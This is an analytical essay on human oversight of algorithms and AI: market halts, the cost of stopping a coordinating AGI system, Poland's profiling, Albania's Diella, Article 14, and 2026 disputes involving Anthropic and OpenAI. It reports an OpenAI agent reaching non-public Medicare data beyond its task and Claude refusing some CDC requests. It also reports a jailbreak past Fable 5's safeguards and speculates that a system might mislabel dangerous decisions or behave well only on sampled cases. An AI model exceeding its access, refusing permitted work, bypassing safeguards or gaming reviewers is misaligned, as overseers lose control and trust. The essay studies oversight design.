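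Knight had also missed an earlier chance to fix its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It changed the controls on that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could fail in different ways. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August losses.

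### How to design a halt

The exchanges' halts worked better than Knight's improvised response largely because people had made the difficult decisions beforehand. Governments that agree on a trigger before a crisis have already met two of the conditions for an effective veto, which are deciding in time and agreeing. Europe's parliaments needed nearly eight weeks to object to a law about strikes. Governments could take just as long to negotiate a trigger, including how many of them must agree to change it, and the trigger could still halt the system within a second.

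A trigger has to be kept up to date, though. In 1988 the exchanges set their first threshold at a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then about 12%. They later raised it to 350 points, but the Dow had grown so much by October 1997 that 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. The market had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. The rule still halted trading that month, and a second halt the same afternoon closed the market for the day.

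The measurement that triggers a halt also has to be independent. A single company calculates the S&P 500, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that a separate body calculate it too, in case the first calculation failed. Governments would have a much stronger reason to want a second source if the coordinating system supplied the figures that could halt it.

Exchanges can also stop one part of the market at a time. South Korea's five-minute "sidecar" pause blocks orders from computer programs while people continue to trade. *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday* (Kim, 2026) describes its use to slow a rise in prices. A narrow halt may not be enough. On 7 July 2026 the Korean exchange blocked programs' sell orders at 10:23 a.m. and still had to stop the whole market at 1:51 p.m. Even during a full halt, American funds that hold Korean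 shares can continue trading (UA.News, *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%*, 2026).

Restarting a market takes as much planning as stopping it. American exchanges reopen each share with an auction that collects buy and sell orders and finds one price for them. After March 2020 they also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares, to give traders some idea of prices. When Thailand's exchange halted trading on 4 March 2026, it asked its members to keep automated trading off from the restart until the close, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026).

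American exchanges also rehearse, testing their market-wide halts four times a year. In 2019, while preparing to practise for a 20% fall, they discovered that they had different plans for opening the next morning. No one-day fall had reached 20% since the exchanges introduced halts in 1988, so without the rehearsal they would have found this out during a crisis.

Two parts of this design don't carry over well to an economy run by an AGI. One is the trigger, because an automatic halt can only cover harm that people have foreseen and can measure. Governments could set thresholds for food deliveries or hospital supplies, but they have no index for many of the things they might object to, so a threshold wouldn't help the government that wants to save a fertiliser plant.

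The other problem is that stopping does not leave every system in a safe state. A trading halt is safe because everyone keeps the shares and money they had, but stopping lorries that carry fresh food or leaving a power grid without a schedule is not. A coordinating system would need a different safe state, perhaps a rule that every plant and port repeats last week's plan until people decide otherwise. That would work for a while, but plants would eventually run short of supplies, such as coal, that nobody had ordered.

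### When everyone's computers stop

The software failures of 2024 and 2025 were accidents, but they show how long recovery can take when a system that many organisations share stops working.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had failed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its costs at $500 million.

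Withdrawing the update protected the computers that hadn't received it yet, but many of the others couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction. Somebody had to start each of those computers in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike's chief executive said that 97% of the affected software was running again on 25 July, six days after the failure. Assuming 15 minutes per repair, 8.5 million repairs would have taken more than 2 million hours of work.

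The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began late on 19 October 2025 at its largest group of data centres, in Virginia. Two automated programs that maintained the network address of a widely used database interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could no longer find the database. Messaging apps, banks, games and Amazon's own shops had problems, and the monitoring service Downdetector received more than 17 million user reports. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

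Engineers restored the address by hand, and the database was working again in under three hours. Most other services recovered during the day, but AWS needed about 15 hours to recover fully. A separate system that manages its servers had lost track of many of them during the outage, and then had more work waiting than it could process. AWS said its engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited new work and restarted parts of the system selectively.

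A planned halt should go better than either of these failures, because people could prepare for it and choose the moment. But both failures affected a small part of the economy, and the engineers who fixed them had working electricity, telephones and shops. After a halt of the coordinating system, engineers might have none of these.

### What a month without the system would cost

A simple formula gives a first estimate of what it would cost to stop the coordinating system:

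cost = daily output × share coordinated × (1 − fallback capacity) × days

Fallback capacity here means the share of the coordinated activity that can continue during a halt. If the world produces $120 trillion a year, or about $329 billion a day, and the system coordinates 70% of it, each day of a halt puts $230 billion of output at risk. A 30-day halt would cost about $5.5 trillion if 20% of that activity can continue, and about $1.4 trillion if 80% can.

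Suppose governments fear that the system is about to cause a $50 trillion loss, which a halt would certainly prevent. A government that considered only money would order the halt if the probability of the loss times $50 trillion exceeded the cost of halting.

| Fallback capacity | Cost of 3 days | Cost of 30 days | Probability of the loss that justifies 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.6 trillion | $5.5 trillion | 11% |
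| 50% | $0.3 trillion | $3.5 trillion | 7% |
| 80% | $0.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 3% |

Officials who put the risk at 6% would let the system continue if there were little fallback capacity, despite an expected loss of $3 trillion. With 80% fallback capacity, they would stop it, even though their legal powers and information would be the same. If they thought a halt had only an even chance of preventing the loss, the probability required to justify one would double, to 22% with little fallback capacity and 6% with 80%.

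Making a halt shorter or narrower also reduces its cost. Stopping a tenth of the coordinated activity costs a tenth as much as stopping all of it, and a three-day halt costs a tenth as much as a 30-day one. This is another reason to suspend one decision or one sector rather than shut down the whole system, when the danger allows it.

Fallback capacity requires spare warehouses, local software and trained staff. If these cost 1% of world output, the bill would be $1.2 trillion a year. Raising fallback capacity from 20% to 80% saves $4.1 trillion in a 30-day halt, so on the cost of halts alone, it pays for itself only if such a halt happens at least once about every three and a half years. Its larger benefit is that halts would cost less, so governments could act on smaller risks. A coordinating system that counted only output would tend to close idle warehouses, and each closure would lower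 the planned cost of production.

Fallback capacity also changes during a halt. It can fall as warehouses empty and diesel generators run out of fuel. If it starts at 80% and drops to 20% after ten days, a 30-day halt costs $4.1 trillion, three times the estimate for a steady 80%. But the formula may also overestimate the cost, because capacity could rise as people learn to manage by hand, and some output is only delayed. A factory can work overtime after the halt, and a family can buy its car a month late.

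This estimate leaves out deaths, so a missed delivery of insulin counts only as the price of the insulin. The $50 trillion figure leaves them out too. Including deaths could make a halt look better or worse, depending on how many people would die with and without one.

The formula also omits cascading failures. It assumes that losing a tenth of activity reduces output by a tenth. But electricity is a small part of output, and losing it would also stop most other production, which depends on it. In July 2024, fewer than 1% of Windows computers failed, but that was enough to ground airlines.

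The formula also assumes that a government can choose how long the system stays off, but a failed restart could keep it off for much longer than planned. If a 30-day stop lasted 90 days, with 20% fallback capacity throughout, the cost would reach $16.6 trillion, and officials who had stopped the system over an 11% risk would have needed a 33% risk to justify it.

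## Officials with the right to overrule an algorithm: Poland, Albania and the EU AI Act

Stopping a whole market or network is rare. Governments that use an algorithm more often give an official the right to reject its answer in a single case while the system keeps running. From 2014 to 2019, Poland used a program to sort unemployed people, and clerks could overrule it but hardly ever did.

### Poland's three profiles

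The program put every registered unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. A job centre clerk interviewed the person at a computer and picked answers from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The program gave each answer a score from 0 to 8 and used the total to choose a profile. The profile determined what help the person could apply for, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights.

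| Profile | Share of the unemployed | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2% | Job placement, plus some other services if the job centre could justify them |
| II | 65% | The widest range of help, including training and subsidised work if there was money, with penalties for not cooperating |
| III | 33% | Little access to these programmes, but no duty to look for work |

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an academic article on the scheme, reports that about a third of unemployed people were formally excluded from most programmes under scoring rules that officials kept secret. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

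A clerk who disagreed with the result could change it, but the recorded share of changes was under 1%. Clerks had little time for each case, some worried about how their supervisors would react, and many assumed the computer was more objective than they were. HIIG adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

The ministry's reasons for the scheme can't have encouraged clerks to overrule the algorithm either. Before 2014 the law gave priority to groups that together made up around 90% of the unemployed, but in 2011 fewer than 13% got a place on any programme, so clerks had wide discretion over who did. The labour ministry couldn't give orders to local job centres, and it introduced profiling partly to regain control of these choices. A clerk who often changed the algorithm's answer would have been taking back the discretion that the ministry wanted to remove.

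### What a low number of changes can mean

A more favourable reading of the same figure is that clerks changed few results because few were wrong. Suppose the program profiles 100,000 people and clerks change 600 results, or 0.6%. Perhaps 600 results were wrong and the clerks corrected them all, or perhaps 12,000 were wrong and they corrected one in twenty. Both give 600 changes, so the figure alone doesn't show which happened.

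Staff opinion is evidence against the favourable reading but doesn't disprove it. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. So many complaints would be surprising if the program were right more than 99% of the time, although a correct profile can also be useless, for example if it entitles somebody to a course that the job centre can't pay for.

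The recorded figure may also be too low. AlgorithmWatch found that some job centres let the computer decide, while staff in others adjusted the results. A clerk who could guess how the scoring worked might choose a different obstacle from the list of 22 during the interview to get the profile she wanted. The record would then show that she had accepted the computer's profile.

Having experienced clerks profile 1,000 people without seeing the computer's answer would show which of the two readings is right. With the numbers above, they should disagree with the computer about 6 times if clerks normally catch every error, and about 120 times if they normally catch one in twenty. Two clerks should assess each person to measure how much clerks disagree with each other. Managers could also plant wrong results among real cases, count how many the clerks corrected, and fix the rest before they affected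 anybody.

Employment records are a limited test of the score. If people in profile III get no training and stay unemployed, the score will seem accurate even if training would have helped them find work. To avoid this problem, a job centre could randomly assign people with scores near the boundary between two profiles to one or the other, and compare how they do.

Outsiders couldn't run any of these tests without access to the system. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a reanalysis of the Polish algorithm by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, notes that restricted access often makes it impossible to know whether such models use reliable data or apply statistics correctly.

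A court ruling eventually ended the scheme. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, had studied statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal against a profile. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner then challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the program could use. This objection was fairly formal and would have applied even if every profile had been correct. The Tribunal agreed, and a later government withdrew profiling in 2019, after five years of use.

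Unlike these clerks, governments facing a coordinating system would have no supervisor to fear and could hire experts. But the Polish program was far easier to oversee. It added up points by fixed rules, which anyone could have checked if the ministry had published them. It didn't generate arguments for its answers or learn which arguments persuaded a particular clerk.

### Albania's AI minister

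On 12 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella to his new cabinet to tackle corruption (Associated Press, *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, 2025). Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on the government's public services website, and appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Its field is public procurement, the state's purchases of goods and services from companies. Rama promised that tenders would become "100%" free of corruption.

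More than a year later there is no good evidence that Diella decides any tender. Rama said from the start that he was not delegating final decisions to it, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, said the project was still in development and staff had only just drafted the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026). Rama said in a later speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that work on the new procurement system was ready to begin and that humans would still make the decisions. The economy minister's target for the system was the autumn of the following year, probably 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*.

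However, according to the news site Charter 97 (2026), the German Council on Foreign Relations said in a December 2025 analysis that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. It's hard to see how it could have done so if the specifications didn't exist until the following September. The head of the agency responsible for procurement is a better source on whether the system was in use.

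The presidential decrees appointing Albania's government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Opposition members of parliament, 39 in all, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those provisions. It refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the Court didn't examine the merits of the complaint because it held that the decrees weren't general rules it could review in this way. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility.

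The majority still said that Diella is a platform with no legal personality, and that using it can't create, extend or transfer any public power. It also said that whatever an official does with AI remains the responsibility of the official or body that the law gave the power to. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that institutions must ensure human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

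The rule is clear, but applying it requires knowing which official holds the power in each tender. ABC Color reported before the ruling that nobody had named a specific person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. This gap does little harm while Diella makes no decisions. The power of suspension, as the Court describes it, also covers manipulated data, but it doesn't obviously cover a system that works as intended and gives bad advice.

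Under Rama's plans, Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, and would assemble a file on every company from more than 40 public registers. An official would still make the decision, so Diella's role would be advisory, but its advice would be important. If a specification for hospital scanners included a feature that only one manufacturer offers, the official could check every bid's score, find no error, and approve a result that the specification had settled in advance.

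Diella also depends on the people who run and maintain it, and Rama leaves them out when he says that technology has no friends. Prosecutors have put the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, in an investigation of allegedly rigged tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* says that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone used the platform in the alleged scheme.

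### Article 14

The European Union has written the right to overrule an algorithm into general law. Article 14 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, a list that includes AI used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. Poland's profiling would probably have qualified. Public procurement isn't on the list, so Article 14 might not cover Diella even if Albania joined the EU. (MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes public-sector decision tools in general as high-risk, which is broader than the Act's list.)

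Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
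- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

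These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review covers the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Most of Article 14 is about making officials able to override an algorithm, by giving them a button, a manual and the authority to use them. Only the item on automation bias addresses whether they are likely to do so, and it requires awareness of the problem without setting a minimum number of errors they should catch. Poland's clerks also had a legal right to override, and every case they let through would have appeared to comply with the law.

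### Green's criticism and what experiments have found

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made a broader version of this complaint in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times. Second, the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, since an official is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, people blame that official, who had little control over the design.

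Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show, with evidence, that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the case before the agency went ahead. Under this proposal, Poland's ministry would have had to run something like the blind test before 2014.

Two experiments published in 2025 support Green's view of people's abilities. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some got advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

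*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in which 44 doctors received six written cases and advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the doctors given sound advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so awareness of its weaknesses was not enough to protect them. The trial was small, and a doctor with a real patient can order a test or ask a colleague.

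Other researchers accept much of this evidence but still support individual oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes organising it the way democracies organise power, on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Overseers would have to justify their decisions, make some of them collectively, and serve limited terms. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer can be effective with enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Their list resembles the five conditions but omits the cost of intervening.

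Green's alternative is also limited, because a review before adoption measures a system's average performance and can't account for an applicant whose circumstances nobody thought of. An official has to be able to help her afterwards. Green's evidence is a good reason not to treat that official as a safeguard for the whole system, but it does little to justify abolishing the job.

### When checking costs more than doing

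Even a good overseer needs time to check an AI's work, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that this will become the main limit on an economy full of AI. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to see whether something worked. The paper points out that the first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Longer tasks with more at stake are harder to check, and many will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

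Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will then skip the checks. In an invented example, an AI plan is worth $50 to a company and costs $1 to produce. It has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage to other people, an expected loss of $100. A check that would prevent the damage costs $80. The company makes $49 if it uses the plan unchecked and loses $31 if it pays for the check, so it skips the check. Counting the expected damage, society as a whole is $51 worse off. A company liable for the damage would drop the plan rather than pay for the check. If the check cost $30, a liable company would pay for it and still make $19. Catalini and colleagues therefore want public investment in cheaper verification as well as liability rules.

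An obvious way to make checking cheaper is to have one AI check another. They warn that this gives false confidence when both AIs have the same blind spots. Two checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. They also expect there to be fewer human checkers as AI takes over the junior work that used to train them.

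The argument is a theoretical model whose result depends on verification staying difficult. That won't always be the case, since the arithmetic of a production plan is much easier to check than to work out. But a government deciding whether to veto a plan usually wants to know how it will affect people, and finding that out still requires someone to investigate in person.

### Reading one decision in ten

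Suppose governments employ 50,000 officials to review the coordinating system's decisions. Each handles 20 cases a day, which allows 24 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. Together they review 1 million decisions a day, or 10% of the 10 million we assumed earlier that the system makes.

That is far more than they need for some purposes. If a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of decisions and officials review *n* decisions chosen at random, the chance that they meet it at least once is

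1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Officials must review 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of coming across, at least once, a fault that occurs once in 10,000. That would take 1,500 officials one day, at 20 reviews each. This assumes that they recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it only one time in ten, they need ten times as many reviews.

| How often the fault occurs | Reviews for a 95% chance, if reviewers always recognise it | If they recognise it one time in ten |
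|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 decisions | 300 | 3,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million |

All 50,000 officials would need three days for 3 million reviews and a month for 30 million.

Reviewing a sample of decisions can reveal a fault, but it doesn't stop every instance of it. If the system makes 10 million decisions a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions affects 1,000 of them. Officials who read a tenth of all decisions will come across about 100 of those, and the other 900 will go ahead. The officials then know the fault exists and can demand a correction everywhere. Sampling therefore works well for faults that are common, visible and repairable, and it takes less work than reading every decision.

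Checking a 10% sample of decisions does little against a single disastrous one, because the officials have only a 10% chance of reading it. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to read 95% of all decisions, which would take 475,000 people. They could improve their odds by giving priority to large or irreversible decisions. But the coordinating system mustn't do the sorting, because it could classify the dangerous decision as routine. It also mustn't learn in advance which cases the officials will read, because it could take extra care with those.

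More reviewers don't help with a fault that looks correct to everyone, because officials would miss it even if they read all 10 million decisions instead of 30,000. The scanner contract with one possible winner is a mild example, because an engineer who knew the market would spot the fault. To find out how many faults of this kind they are missing, governments would have to follow up some decisions and compare the results in the clinic or the factory with what the system had predicted, which could take ten years for a power station.

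## A government stops a deployed model: the United States and Anthropic in 2026

In June 2026 the United States government sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and that night two of the models stopped working for every customer. The government used a much larger power than Poland's clerks had, since they could correct only one profile at a time while the program kept running.

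The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that Anthropic had never released it widely. Fable 5, which the public could use, is the same underlying model with safeguards meant to block those abilities.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and relied on export controls, which let the government require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Export law can also treat access by a foreigner inside the United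 States as an export, so the order covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. In a hypothetical example, a service has 100 million users, 40 million of them American, but on the night of the order the company can prove that only 5 million are citizens. It has to cut off the other 95 million to be sure of blocking the 60 million the order covers. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* just after midnight, about seven hours after the letter arrived, that both models were off.

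The government acted because a company it trusted had reported a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It said that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

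There is a reasonable case for the government as well. A technique demonstrated on minor flaws may also work on serious ones, and a partial bypass matters more when the model behind it is Mythos. Anthropic had also spent months telling people how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought the company had written the legal case against itself. But the letter gave no details and officials described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

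The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer. This ended what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 began returning to the public on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations.

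Lutnick gave two reasons. In his letter he mentioned an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", and in public he said his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Neither reason explains what had changed. Anthropic may have fixed something, or officials may have decided that the danger had never been large.

The order easily met most of the five conditions for a veto. Deciding and agreeing took no time because one department could act alone. Carrying it out was easy because customers used Fable 5 through Anthropic's own services, which staff could switch off. Girnus noted that American limits on exporting encryption software in the 1990s had mostly failed. People can't copy a model that stays on somebody else's servers the way they can copy a program they already have. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, as a company with American staff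 and a planned sale of shares would.

The losses were bearable partly because they fell on people other than those who gave the order. Anthropic lost business and its customers lost a tool, while the Commerce Department lost almost nothing. In Greece, by contrast, the voters who refused the lenders' terms had to queue at the cash machines themselves.

Officials who don't bear the losses from a halt will order one more readily, whether or not it is justified. A veto is defined as effective partly by whether its holders would use it when needed, so the definition covers missed dangers but not false alarms. Suppose officials receive 20 credible reports of jailbreaks a year and stop the model for 18 days each time. They would never miss a real danger, but the model would be off for 360 days. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair process,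 set out in statute and based on technical evidence. That would reduce false alarms but take longer than one evening.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Some observers suspected that the order was a punishment, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

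The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accept. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called its concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

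Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

The Pentagon's main complaint is about depending on a supplier that can refuse. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. Emil Michael, the official responsible for the Pentagon's research, was blunter on television in November, in remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and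 that the Pentagon's supply chain is made up of weapons developers. Those restrictions are broader than the two that, according to the California court, Anthropic insisted on.

The complaint rests on a serious principle, which is that voters can remove a government that misuses an army but not the management of a software company. Anthropic said it accepted this and that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It was refusing to sell its product for two purposes, which suppliers are ordinarily free to do.

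Hegseth's word "veto" also overstates what Anthropic had. The limits existed only in a contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military was using Claude, so it would have failed two of the five conditions, knowing about a breach and being able to stop one. A government would be in much the same position if it had signed an agreement with a coordinating system's operator but couldn't inspect the system. The Pentagon's reaction suggests that even a right this weak can provoke retaliation.

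Anthropic's real power was that it could afford to refuse to sign. It had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and it told the courts that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. But in November it sold shares on the stock market at a valuation that a television interviewer put at almost $2 trillion.

### Two laws and two rulings

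Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She noted that the Pentagon had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and had kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards. She permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which covers sabotage by an adversary.

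The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law covers a risk from "any person", and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they reasoned that Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic couldn't touch the model after delivering it. They also held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malice too.

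Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused some requests from researchers at a federal agency. Judge Lin's ruling describes such an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the government one. According to the ruling, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that Claude would fail in a battle, but better evidence that a buyer can't know in advance everything a model will refuse to do.

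The government needed to win only one of the two rulings to expose contractors who use Claude to legal risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The surviving designation is still in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major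 cases since 2018.

The Pentagon quickly ordered a veto over software it buys, but even with rival products available, it could not stop using Claude at once without risking its own operations. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, yet the government required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months, and the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its work with the company was 30 September. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

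### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

Officials in both disputes knew what they wanted to stop, but Australia's government had no chance to stop an AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

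Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From 10 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from the second day, the agency that runs Medicare |

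Only after those nine days did the news reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. The gap before OpenAI told anyone in government was 83 days. (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, as it still was in America, and the notice to 10 September. Counting between those dates gives 84, but they come from different time zones.)

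OpenAI sent the notice to an address where the public reports security problems. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later in a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on the fifth day. If the notice had announced a plan and allowed 72 hours for objections, almost half that time would have passed before anybody read it, and the window would have closed before anybody confirmed the facts.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected, but now thought it better to report with partial information. He also agreed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the incident in a review of its own past work,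 but a government that depends on a company for its knowledge can't count on the company to look.

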